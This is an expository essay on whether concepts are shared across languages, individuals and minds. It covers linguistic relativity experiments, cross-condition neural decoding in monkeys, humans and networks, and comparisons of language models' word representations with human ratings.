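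Steven Pinker made a more general objection to experiments like Levinson's, saying that speakers of different languages "tilt in different directions in a woolly task" but don't have differently structured minds (quoted in Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026, *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*). Athanasopoulos and colleagues reply that this objection works only if fixed concepts underlie the tilting. If people assemble every concept as they need it, the tilting is just what concepts are like. This is a fair reply to Pinker, but it doesn't help the sharing reading. If people can assemble a concept for the occasion, they may also be able to assemble one they don't normally use, as the Tzeltal speakers did.

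Some effects of language are harder to explain as the result of an ambiguous question. English speakers talk about a "long" night, while Greek speakers more often describe duration in terms of quantity. Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Casasanto and colleagues asked speakers of both languages to estimate how long something lasted. English speakers overestimated the time when a line grew longer, and Greek speakers overestimated it when a container filled up more. The difference remained when a verbal task kept people from silently putting the problem into words. But after English speakers practised describing duration in terms of quantity, they started to make the same mistakes as Greek speakers.

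This suggests that people who speak different languages can think about time differently. It also suggests that they share something, because both groups were estimating how long the same events lasted. Otherwise it would make no sense to say that the line misled one group and the container misled the other.

Barsalou (2023), in *Implications of Grounded Cognition for Conceptual Processing Across Cultures*, says he has always assumed that cultures differ greatly in their concepts, because people learn concepts from the situations they encounter, and these vary. Scots, for instance, have the word "smirr" for a kind of fine rain. But he points out that this variation is no more of a problem for embodied theories than for amodal ones. If people learn amodal concepts from experience, those concepts will vary between cultures too. Cultural differences therefore give no special support to the idea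 that meaning depends on the body.

### From "varies" to "shares nothing"

Even people who share a language differ in how they think about ordinary things. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half the participants answered about animals and half about politicians. The researchers asked each question twice, and participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time.

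The researchers then grouped people by their patterns of answers, using a statistical method that keeps the number of groups small unless the answers differ enough to justify more. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, gave a slightly lower figure for penguins, about 12%. She said people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one.

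Marti and colleagues also report that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical question. This figure is hard to interpret. If a question has two possible answers, random pairs should agree about half the time when opinion is evenly split and more often when it isn't. The reported figure is as low as 33% for some concepts, so it can't be a simple rate of agreement.

The groups are better evidence of variation, but people in different groups don't have entirely different concepts. A reliable difference in some of their answers is enough to put them in different groups. When the researchers asked another 1,000 people about particular features, most of those asked about seals agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues say that their results don't support the idea that every use of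 a concept is distinct.

Two different concepts can have something in common in several ways. They might share a fixed core. For example, everyone who thinks of a triangle might think of three sides and add whatever size or colour suits the occasion.

Concepts can also overlap without having a core. Suppose one person's concept of a game involves rules and rivals, another's involves rivals and fun, and a third's involves fun and rules. Any two of these concepts share a feature, but no feature belongs to all three. Casasanto and Lupyan base their argument that concepts have no core partly on Wittgenstein's observation that no single property is common to everything people call a game. Even if they are right, concepts might still overlap, but overlap isn't enough for a universal abstraction, because a fourth person's concept might involve only luck and have nothing in common with the first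 person's.

A third possibility is that concepts have the same structure but different features. The device that compares quantities using dots and the one that uses pressure pads have no sensory features in common, but the relations among their results are the same. Someone who looks only for common features would wrongly conclude that the devices share nothing.

How researchers measure concepts also affects how much people seem to share. Hampton and Alessia Passanisi asked students how typical certain things were of a category and how important certain features were for belonging to it. Pairs of students who agreed about which sports were typical were no more likely than other pairs to agree about which features of sports were important. So low agreement on one measure can't show that two people have nothing in common.

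Some philosophers argue that people must share a concept in order to disagree about it. If one person says penguins are heavy and another says they aren't, they contradict each other only if both are talking about penguins. Hampton calls this the publicity constraint and says its extent is much debated. It may require only that both people refer to the same birds, which they could do with somewhat different concepts. Even then, people with different opinions about penguins don't necessarily mean different things by "penguin".

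### Comparing patterns of distances

Representational similarity is a way to look for common structure. Researchers compare two minds by the pattern of distances among their concepts, not by the concepts' raw features. In an invented example, two speakers rate how different three objects are:

| Pair | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and mug | 1 | 2 |
| Cup and spoon | 3 | 6 |
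| Mug and spoon | 4 | 8 |

The second speaker's numbers are always twice as large as the first's, so no value matches. But both speakers put the cup closest to the mug, and both put the mug four times as far from the spoon as from the cup.

The difference in scale does not affect a correlation. The first speaker's three ratings average about 2.67 and differ from that average by −1.67, 0.33 and 1.33. The second speaker's ratings average about 5.33 and differ from that average by −3.33, 0.67 and 2.67. Each of these differences is twice the corresponding difference for the first speaker, so the correlation is exactly 1.

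Three distances are weak evidence, since a random ordering of them would match the first speaker's one time in six. Larger sets of concepts are more informative because they have many more distances to compare. Ten concepts have 45 distances among them, and 1,010 have more than half a million.

Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Lupyan made this kind of comparison for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used patterns in large collections of text to estimate how close each word was in meaning to its neighbours, then checked whether its translation had similar neighbours. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best, while words for common actions, artefacts and natural kinds matched much less well. Languages also matched better if they were related, or if their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

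The concepts that seem furthest from particular sensations were among those that matched best. This is a problem for anyone who infers that concepts like MORE THAN vary from the fact that concepts of actions and objects do. However, the study compared how people use words in writing, which isn't a direct measure of how they think.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues examined 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages, looking for single words that cover two of the concepts. Persian, for example, has a word that covers grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in the Caucasus, has one that covers grief and anxiety. Language families differed considerably in which emotions they grouped together. But in all of the families, how pleasant an emotion is and how much it arouses the body helped explain the groupings.

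### How a match can mislead

Suppose three towns lie along a road, with the second 1 kilometre past the first and the third 3 kilometres past the second. The distances between them are 1, 3 and 4, which match the first speaker's ratings of the cup, mug and spoon, but a map of the road doesn't represent a cup, a mug and a spoon. A pattern of distances alone can't determine what the items are. Something else has to, such as how the person uses the concepts or what caused them to form.

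Matching distances can also hide a difference in meaning. Someone might space the numbers from 1 to 9 equally but think "more" means "fewer". All their distances would match everyone else's, including the four steps between 3 and 7, but they would give the wrong answer whenever asked which of two numbers is more. To discover this, researchers would have to ask for judgements as well as distances.

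People might also reach the same distances by considering different features. One speaker might compare the cup, mug and spoon by shape, and another by what people do with them. A candle holder shaped like a mug would reveal the difference, because the first speaker would put it near the mug and the second would not.

A correlation can even miss a difference in the pattern itself. Adding 10 to each of the first speaker's ratings gives 11, 13 and 14, which still correlate perfectly with 1, 3 and 4. But the three objects are now almost equally far apart, so the cup and mug are no longer an especially close pair. Researchers who compare language models with people by this method face the same problems.

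### The variation that would count

A single shared abstraction would refute the claim that people share none, so anyone defending it has to show variation in the concepts most likely to be shared. Numbers, MORE THAN and simple logical concepts such as NOT are better tests than PENGUIN or GRIEF.

Variation rules out shared meaning only if it also affects content. Chinese numbers the days of the week from Monday. Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe a study by Zhuang and Vanek in which Chinese speakers worked out dates faster when the questions used numbers instead of names, while English speakers slowed down. But four days after Monday is Friday in both languages. People can differ in speed, in imagery or in which part of the brain is active and still make the same judgements.

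To defend the context reading, someone would need evidence that people's judgements change between occasions when the relevant facts stay the same. For example, a person might accept that nine beans are more than six but deny that nine bell strokes are more than six, even after hearing every stroke and understanding the question. Picturing something different in each case wouldn't be enough.

To support the sharing reading, the defender would need two groups who each apply their own concept consistently but disagree about new cases, even when both have the same information and understand what the researcher is asking. If the groups had nothing in common, knowing one group's judgements would not help predict the other's. Existing measurements show much more agreement than that. Hampton reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between different people's typicality rankings in Barsalou's experiments,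 which suggests that their concepts had something in common but were not identical in every detail.

Evidence from humans can count more strongly against the sharing reading than for it. If people, whose bodies are so similar, did not all share even the concept MORE THAN, it would be hard to believe that all minds share it. But if all people do share it, that could be because their bodies are so similar, and a mind with a very different body might still have a different concept.

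## Designing a test that tells learned abstraction from its absence

To compare the concept MORE THAN across very different minds, researchers first need a way to test whether each mind has it. A learner without the concept could still answer questions about quantity correctly, either by memorising the answers or by judging something that usually goes along with quantity, such as how much of a tray the beans cover. To rule out both, researchers can test each part of the definition of learned abstraction, above all whether the learner can apply the concept to new cases.

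### From the definition to a procedure

Suppose researchers want to know whether a learner has an abstraction for few and many, where "few" means three or four beans and "many" means eight or nine. The learner can see beans on a tray or feel them in a cloth bag. The researchers could proceed like this:

1. Choose the property, here whether there are few beans or many, and fix the right answers in advance.
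2. Vary everything else, including the beans' size, colour, weight and spacing, so that none of it predicts the answer.
3. Hold out a whole condition. The learner practises with trays and never with bags.
4. Test transfer by handing over a bag and recording the answer, without telling the learner whether it was right.
5. Look for an internal code for quantity that is the same for trays and bags.
6. Intervene on that code and see whether the answers change as predicted.
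7. Rule out memorised cases and surface cues by checking what the learner has met before and how well a cruder rule would do.

| Step | Prediction if the learner has the abstraction | Prediction if it doesn't | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the property | Right answers on familiar trays | Often right answers too | The property always comes with another one, such as weight |
| Vary everything else | Answers stay the same when size or spacing changes | Answers follow whatever feature the learner relies on | Two features still vary together, or the changes distract a capable learner |
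| Hold out a condition | Practice with trays is enough | The learner needs practice with bags as well | The learner met bags before the experiment |
| Test transfer | Right answers from the first bag | Guesses or consistent mistakes | Fast learning looks like transfer, and misunderstanding the task looks like failure |
| Look for a shared code | A classifier trained on trays works on bags | It guesses or gets bags backwards | A shared button press looks like a shared concept, and a shift in overall activity hides a shared code |
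| Intervene | Answers about trays and bags shift the same way | Only answers about trays shift, or the two shift in opposite ways | The intervention disrupts everything, or a backup system compensates |
| Rule out memory and cues | Success survives the checks | Success disappears | Nobody thought of the cue that matters, or removing a cue makes the task too hard |

Removing one surface cue can leave another in place. Nine beans usually cover more of a tray than three, so a researcher might shrink the nine until they cover the same area. But if the beans are round, the nine small ones still have about 1.7 times the total edge length of the three large ones, and a learner that responds to edges will still answer correctly. The researcher needs some trays on which relying on area gives the wrong answer and others on which relying on edge length does.

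Brain studies have the same problem. In an experiment on how people think about themselves and others, each trial began with cue words such as "Mother" or "Present Self", and a classifier could have told the conditions apart by the length of the words. *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition* describes two checks. Decoding still worked when the cues had the same length, and a classifier trained to tell "Mother" from "Queen" could also tell "Present Self" from "Past Self", although the two pairs look nothing alike. In both pairs, one person is closer to the participant than the other.

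Random assignment is a more general safeguard. In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, each object stood for an operation, such as swapping a figure's hat, and the researchers assigned objects to operations at random for each participant. A classifier that worked across objects therefore couldn't be relying on what they looked like. The researchers also held out whole attributes, for example by training a classifier on operations involving hats and shapes, then testing it on operations involving limbs.

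### Cross-condition decoding with four cases

Researchers look for a shared code using cross-condition decoding, in which they train a classifier to read a property from internal activity in one condition and test it in another. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews the use of this method to test for abstraction in the brain, including studies that compared one sense with another.

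The simplest version for beans has four cases, since the beans can be few or many and either seen or touched. Each pair of numbers below gives the activity of a hypothetical learner's two internal units, A and B, in that order. The last row describes a different learner, which has one unit for each case.

| Code | Seen, few | Seen, many | Touched, few | Touched, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
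| Swapped | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Separate | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The linear classifier multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and answers "many" if the total is above a threshold. Training it means finding weights and a threshold that give the right answers for the seen items.

In the shared code, the seen items differ only in unit A, so the classifier learns a weight of 1 for unit A, a weight of 0 for unit B, and a threshold of 0.5. Unit A is also 0 for a touched item with few beans and 1 for a touched item with many. The classifier therefore classifies both touched items correctly without having been trained on any touched examples.

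The swapped code is identical for seen items, so the classifier learns the same rule. But touched items with few beans now have 1 in unit A and those with many have 0, so the classifier gets both wrong.

With separate units, the classifier learns a weight of −1 for the unit that responds to few seen beans, a weight of +1 for the unit that responds to many, and a threshold of 0. Neither unit responds to touch, so the total for every touched item is 0, exactly on the threshold. In a real brain, random noise would then determine the answer, and the classifier would be right about half the time.

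Ordinary decoding can't distinguish these codes. If researchers train and test a classifier on seen items, then train and test it again on touched items, it performs perfectly in all three codes. This shows only that the learner's activity contains information about quantity, which would also be true if the learner had memorised each case separately.

An intervention should also have different results under the three codes. Suppose researchers find the change in activity that turns "few" into "many" for seen beans, and apply it while the learner is touching beans. In the shared and swapped codes, the change adds 1 to unit A, turning (0, 1) into (1, 1). Under the shared code, the learner should then judge that a bag of few beans holds many. Under the swapped code, (0, 1) stands for many and (1, 1) for few, so the learner should judge that a bag of many beans holds few. With separate units,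 the change affects only the units for sight, so judgements by touch should stay the same.

A classifier can fail to transfer from sight to touch even when both share a code for quantity. If touching something raised the activity of unit A by 2 whatever the quantity, the touched items in the shared code would be at (2, 1) and (3, 1). Moving from few to many would still add 1 to unit A, as it does for sight, but both items would be over the classifier's threshold. The classifier would answer "many" both times and get one of the two right, the same score as guessing.

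Comparing directions solves this problem. For each sense, researchers draw an arrow from the point for few to the point for many, then calculate the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 1 for the shared code, with or without the shift, because the arrows point the same way. It is −1 for the swapped code, whose arrows point in opposite directions, and 0 for separate units, whose arrows are at right angles.

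The shared code also records in unit B which sense the beans came from. Unlike Locke's general ideas, it doesn't have to leave anything out. Marcus Benna argued similarly at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) that neurons could represent an abstract feature by discarding everything else about the examples, but then they could represent only that feature. So finding that a brain region carries information about the senses doesn't show that it lacks an abstraction.

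### Monkeys and a hidden rule

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used cross-condition decoding in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey held down a button and saw one of four abstract pictures. It had to release the button for two of the pictures and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a drink, while correct responses to the others only avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial.

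After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to each of the four pictures reversed without warning, and it reversed again after another 50 to 70. The researchers call each set of rules a context. Nothing on the screen showed which context applied, except a coloured frame on a few trials that the researchers left out of the analysis. Trials in the same context had nothing in common except that they tended to come one after another.

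The monkeys usually got the first picture after a switch wrong, as anyone would, but then did better than chance on pictures they hadn't yet seen since the switch. They seemed to infer from one changed rule that the others had changed too.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons, with 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. The hippocampus is important for memory, and the other two areas, both in the frontal lobes, help with rules and decisions. Two contexts, two responses and two outcomes give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each division, the researchers trained a linear classifier on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining condition from each. They repeated this for every choice of held-out conditions and averaged the scores.

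Ordinary decoding worked for most of the 35 divisions in all three areas, including many irrelevant to the task, but cross-condition decoding worked for very few. Just before a picture appeared, cross-condition decoding worked for the context and the outcome of the previous trial in all three areas. For the monkey's previous action, it worked in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although ordinary decoding worked there.

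The results changed once the picture was on the screen. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding of context was then about 90% accurate, but cross-condition decoding was at chance, as it would be with the separate units in the bean example. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the picture appeared, ordinary decoding was equally accurate and cross-condition decoding reached about 80%. Ordinary decoding alone would not have distinguished these two results.

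When the monkeys made mistakes, the accuracy of cross-condition decoding of context fell by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each frontal area. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding, which was not significantly worse. But its average drop was similar, at 5 to 7 points, and much more variable. So the results connect the monkeys' performance with the code for context, but are weak evidence that the code's abstract form mattered.

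The experiment leaves a gap at the third step because the researchers held conditions out from the classifier, but the monkeys had practised all eight many times. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that conditions new to the classifier are a good stand-in for conditions new to the animal. They also accept that a monkey could make the same inference from a memorised table of every possible sequence of trials, without representing the context.

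### A network that knows eight digits

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small neural network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as larger than 4 or not. After training, ordinary decoding could distinguish the groups in all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four, using activity in the last hidden layer, just before the output. Only the odd-even and large-small divisions passed cross-condition decoding.

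These results don't establish that the network has the concepts ODD NUMBER and MORE THAN FOUR. It did group digits that look quite different, such as 1 and 3, and the raw images didn't contain this grouping, so it wasn't picking up a visual resemblance. But it could have learned eight separate facts, such as that a 1 is odd and a 2 is even, and the need to give the same answer for 1 and 3 could have pushed their codes together. The researchers describe the two groupings as arbitrary choices, and the network would presumably have learned a meaningless grouping, such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 against the rest, in the same way. Anyone who understood odd numbers could classify 9 as odd, but the network was never given a 9.

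Cross-condition decoding can therefore succeed even when a learner has memorised every case, since the code the conditions share may come from their shared answer. To find out whether the learner can go beyond its training, researchers have to hold conditions out from the learner as well as from the classifier. They should also use different responses in different conditions, such as pressing a key for trays and speaking for bags.

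### Human neurons during inference

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), by Hristos Courellis, Ueli Rutishauser and colleagues, reports a human version of the monkey experiment. Neurosurgical patients who already had electrodes in their brains learned which response went with each picture, and the correct responses changed when a hidden context switched. A patient who understood this could learn that the correct response to one picture had changed and infer the new responses to the others.

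The team recorded single neurons in the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the frontal and temporal cortex. Only neurons in the hippocampus represented several features of the task at once in an abstract form, and only after patients had learned to make the inference. The result was similar whether patients had learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions. So a few sentences of explanation seem able to produce much the same kind of abstract representation as experience, at least in people who already know the language and can see the pictures.

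Medical Xpress (2024) quotes Rutishauser as calling this the first direct demonstration that the human hippocampus is involved in learning abstract knowledge. "Involved" is accurate because the electrodes recorded activity without changing it. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's account, concludes that the hippocampus is important for acquiring and using abstract knowledge quickly. To show that people need this code to make the inference, researchers would have to alter it.

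Experiments on monkeys have come closer to the intervention step. In *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, researchers used ultrasound to briefly disrupt three connected brain regions in macaques doing reversal tasks. Disrupting any of the three made the animals worse at the tasks, in different ways. But disrupting a whole region is like shaking the learner in the bean example. It can show that the region matters, as semantic dementia does for the front of the temporal lobes, but it doesn't let researchers change a code from "few" to "many" and check that the answers change to match.

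A real population of neurons can also mix the codes in the table. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that some neurons in mice fired on only one of four types of trial, like the separate units. Others fired similarly on both types of trial within one hidden context and differently in the other context, like unit A in the shared code.

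### From hidden rules to the meaning of words

These experiments show that brains can form an abstraction whose examples look nothing alike, which counts against the view that neural codes are always specific to the occasion. But the hidden context was which rules were in force, and neither the monkeys nor the patients needed a word for it.

The conditions also didn't differ in the ways that matter to the dispute about embodiment. According to *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing*, researchers interpret successful transfer as showing that a code tolerates whatever differs between the training and test conditions. In the monkey experiment, the pictures, responses and rewards differed. But the monkeys took in every picture by sight and always used the same button, so the results can't show whether a code would survive a change of sense or body. An embodied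 theorist could accept all the results and still say that the code for context is built from vision and movement.

Two other kinds of recording come closer to word meaning. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that neurons in the human hippocampus responded to a particular noun as people read, and became active again at a pronoun that referred to that noun. "She" looks nothing like the noun it replaces, so the neurons can't have been responding to the shape of the word. This shows that a reader can keep track of what a sentence is about, which is a different ability from applying a concept to a new case.

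The other kind is relevant to the context reading. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pictures in several contexts. They identified 597 neurons that responded to particular pictures and 200 that responded to the context, and concluded that largely distinct groups of neurons represent pictures and context. This resembles the shared code for beans, in which one unit represents the quantity and another the sense. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, likewise report that context did not affect the responses of neurons in this part of the brain.

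The context reading predicts that the brain's code for a thing will change with the occasion, so these results count against that reading for the particular things pictured. But they don't show how the brain represents kinds of things, because a neuron that always responds to pictures of the Eiffel Tower might not respond to any other tower.

A direct test of word meaning would combine what these studies did separately. Researchers could train a classifier on brain activity while people look at trays of beans, then test it while they feel bags of beans, hear bells, and read sentences such as "Most of the guests had left." If the classifier worked in all three tests, with different responses in each condition, the people would have a code for quantity that spans the senses and language. This wouldn't show that a learner with a different body has the same abstraction.

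### What a failed test can show

A classifier can fail because the learner has no abstraction, or because the researchers looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. After the picture appeared, the monkeys' hippocampus still had an abstract code for context, but their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex no longer had the one it had shown less than a second earlier. Anyone who had recorded only the prefrontal area during that period would have concluded that the monkeys had no such code.

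Failures can also be specific to one part of an experiment. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), researchers trained classifiers to read whether something was on the left or right of a screen while people played a game of chasing prey. In one test, on neural activity for the position of the prey that wasn't being chased, the classifier scored 0.44, a little below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet the researchers found that the codes for the player's position and for both kinds of prey partly overlapped, and that a linear transformation could turn one into another. The brain had information about the prey that wasn't being chased, and its code was related to the others, but the classifier couldn't use it in that form.

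Individual learners differ too. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes two monkeys that learned the same task. One had a stronger neural signal for the shapes it saw, while the other, which had needed longer training, had a stronger signal for the rule. Networks trained for longer also developed a stronger signal for the rule, so an animal that fails a test in its first month of training might pass it in its third.

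Researchers can make a negative result more convincing by showing that their method would have found the abstraction if it had been there. Bernardi and colleagues had such a check for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Cross-condition decoding there was at chance for context but above chance for the monkey's action and the expected reward, so the recordings were good enough to reveal some abstractions. But even a convincing failure concerns only one property in one system after one course of training, and further failures would still not cover systems that nobody has tested or built.

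To show that something is impossible, a person needs an argument that covers every case at once. The swapped code provides a small example. No linear classifier can get all four of its cases right, even if researchers train it on all four. Call the weights for units A and B *a* and *b*, and the threshold *t*. The four cases require the following:

- Seen, few, at (0, 0): 0 must not be above *t*.
- Touched, few, at (1, 1): *a* + *b* must not be above *t*.
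- Seen, many, at (1, 0): *a* must be above *t*.
- Touched, many, at (0, 1): *b* must be above *t*.

If *a* and *b* are both above *t*, their sum is above 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is above *t*. This contradicts the requirement for touched items with few beans.

The proof applies to every linear classifier that reads only these two units, because it starts from what they all have in common. It does not apply to any other classifier. If the learner had a third unit that was active only when A and B were both active, a linear classifier with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5 would get all four cases right.

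Someone who claims that no mind could have a universal abstraction would have to say what every possible learner has in common, then derive from it that learners with different bodies must end up with different content. It isn't enough that they all learn from experience, as the devices with dots and pressure pads showed.

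## Comparing the concepts of language models with those of people

A language model that has processed only text has no body or senses, so we can use it to test the learning reading (that no learner without a body can acquire a concept) in a way we cannot with humans. If the model had the concept MORE THAN, the learning reading would be false.

Two things complicate this test. First, people with bodies wrote the training text about things they had seen, held and felt, so a language model might have inherited its grounding, or connection to the world, from them. Second, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), text contains information about which concepts are similar and how they combine, but not the sensory experience itself. A model without senses has to infer what a lemon is like from what people write about lemons and similar things.

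Even if a language model inherited the grounding of a concept from people, it would still have acquired that concept without having a body, which would contradict the claim that learning a concept requires one. A defender could instead make the weaker claim that every concept depends on somebody's body, even if not the learner's.

Developers train many current models on images as well as text, which also complicates the comparison. These models still have no body, but they get something like sensory input, so they are weaker evidence about what a learner can get from text alone.

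### Rating words as people do

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four language models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

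The models received almost the same instructions as the people. But when asked how much they experienced something by smelling it, the models kept responding that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience it that way. This turned the task into predicting what people would say.

Because people disagree with one another, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of the 28 comparisons for the non-sensorimotor scales (seven scales and four models), but in only 4 of the 24 for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement. Those six sensory and motor results all came from GPT-4, which also did as well as people on all seven non-sensorimotor scales.

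The researchers also used representational similarity, which compares the patterns of distances among words. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the match with people was about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.21 lower for motor features. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, it was about 0.23 lower for sensory features and about 0.22 lower for motor features, so only OpenAI's models matched people less well on motor features than on sensory ones.

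Newer models have since superseded all four. The ratings from OpenAI's models date from May and June 2023. The researchers later found that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, performed about as well as GPT-4, but it is also old by now.

### The effect of training on images

OpenAI and Google had trained GPT-4 and Gemini on images as well as text, but GPT-3.5 and PaLM only on text. Xu, Peng and colleagues used this difference to look for an effect of visual training, and found that the more closely a scale was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales, compared with about 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

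GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of the images. A better test is to compare a text-only model with an image-trained model built directly on it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) included several such pairs among the 30 models they tested in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using questions such as which fruit has the roughest skin. Yang and colleagues found no clear advantage for the image-trained models, but in four pairs the image-trained model scored higher every time, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The best model got 69% of the questions right, compared with 86% for people.

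Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared text-only models with matched models also trained on images to study how models move from a concept like PUG to one like MAMMAL. Training on images hardly changed what the models had learned about which kinds belong to which, but it helped them use this knowledge to answer questions. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may therefore be due less to images than it first appears. However, the models trained on images had already learned from text, and a model that learned from both together might benefit more.

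### Listing what comes to mind

In a rating task, the question specifies which feature to rate. In *The Grounding Gap* (May 2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou instead asked 21 models for four properties or situations that each of 293 abstract nouns brought to mind. The nouns were translated from a German experiment. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor, internal states and emotions, social, and verbal associations. For "art", a painting would count as sensorimotor and a feeling of awe as an internal state.

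For each category, they checked whether the nouns that drew many answers of that kind from people also drew many from the models. Averaged over the four categories, no model correlated with people above about 0.37, while they estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment used 236 abstract words and different categories. The best model reached 0.36, against 0.91 for people. In the first experiment, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. The models also resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

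Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but the second experiment also found a smaller, though still large, gap for concrete words. The best model reached only 0.53 on those, while groups of people again correlated above 0.9.

The human figures also make the models look further from people than they may be, because they compare the average of one group with the average of another. In the second experiment, about 30 people responded to each word, and averaging removes most of their individual quirks. A standard formula, the Spearman-Brown formula, can estimate the correlation *r* between two individuals from the correlation between two groups:

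30*r* / (1 + 29*r*) = 0.91, so *r* ≈ 0.25

On the same assumptions, one person's answers would correlate with a group's average at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. Ten runs of one model are probably more like ten answers from one person than answers from a group, so it may be fairer to compare the best model's 0.36 with a figure closer to 0.48. But the quirks of individual models wouldn't explain why models from different companies all differ from people in the same direction.

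The same 21 models did much better at rating 751 nouns on 14 named scales, such as colour, emotion and quantity. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. The paper gives the human ceiling as about 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in an appendix, where the ceilings for individual scales range from 0.62 to 0.91. An average of 0.89 would require nearly all the scales to be at the top of that range, so 0.78 is more plausible. If 0.78 is correct, the best models already match the human ratings about as closely as another group of people would.

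The sensory weakness that researchers found in 2023 also seems to have shrunk. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.87 on the sensory scales and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.88. Movement is still their weak point, with scores of 0.39 and 0.12 on the one scale about it. The 2023 research used different words and scales, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these. Training on images didn't help in this study. The image-trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters matched people less well than the Qwen3 models of the same sizes, in both the listing and the rating tasks.

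### Turning internal features up

Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two small models from Google's Gemma family. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break this activity down into many features that are easier to interpret. For most of the rating scales, they found a feature that correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time.

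They then fixed one feature at a time at a high value while the smaller model listed properties. Raising a social feature produced 14.7% more social properties, and raising a feature for internal states produced 9.4% more internal-state properties. The sensory and motor features each produced about 5% more sensorimotor properties.

This causal intervention shows that these features influence what the model lists. The researchers call it a sanity check, because forcing a feature up overrides what the model would normally do and doesn't close the gap with people. It is also less informative than the intervention on the code for beans. Changing "few" to "many" in that code should make the learner misjudge a particular bag, whereas listing more social properties isn't a correct or incorrect judgement.

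### Human-like structure from text prediction

A different group, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied models that had learned only by predicting text. Their main model, LLaMA3-70B, was not trained on images or human feedback, so it is a cleaner test of the learning reading than GPT-4. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked it for the word. It got 80% right with one worked example in the prompt and 89% with 24.

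The researchers changed the context by changing the worked examples. They recorded the model's internal activity for each description and measured the distances among the concepts. The distances with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the distances with 120. This counts against the context reading for this model, since the relations among its concepts stayed much the same. But each concept's description also stayed the same, so the context changed less than it does between playing a piano and carrying one upstairs.

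The distances also correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The researchers then used the model's internal activity to predict how people rated things on particular features, such as animals on speed. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the median correlation between the predictions and the ratings was 0.82.

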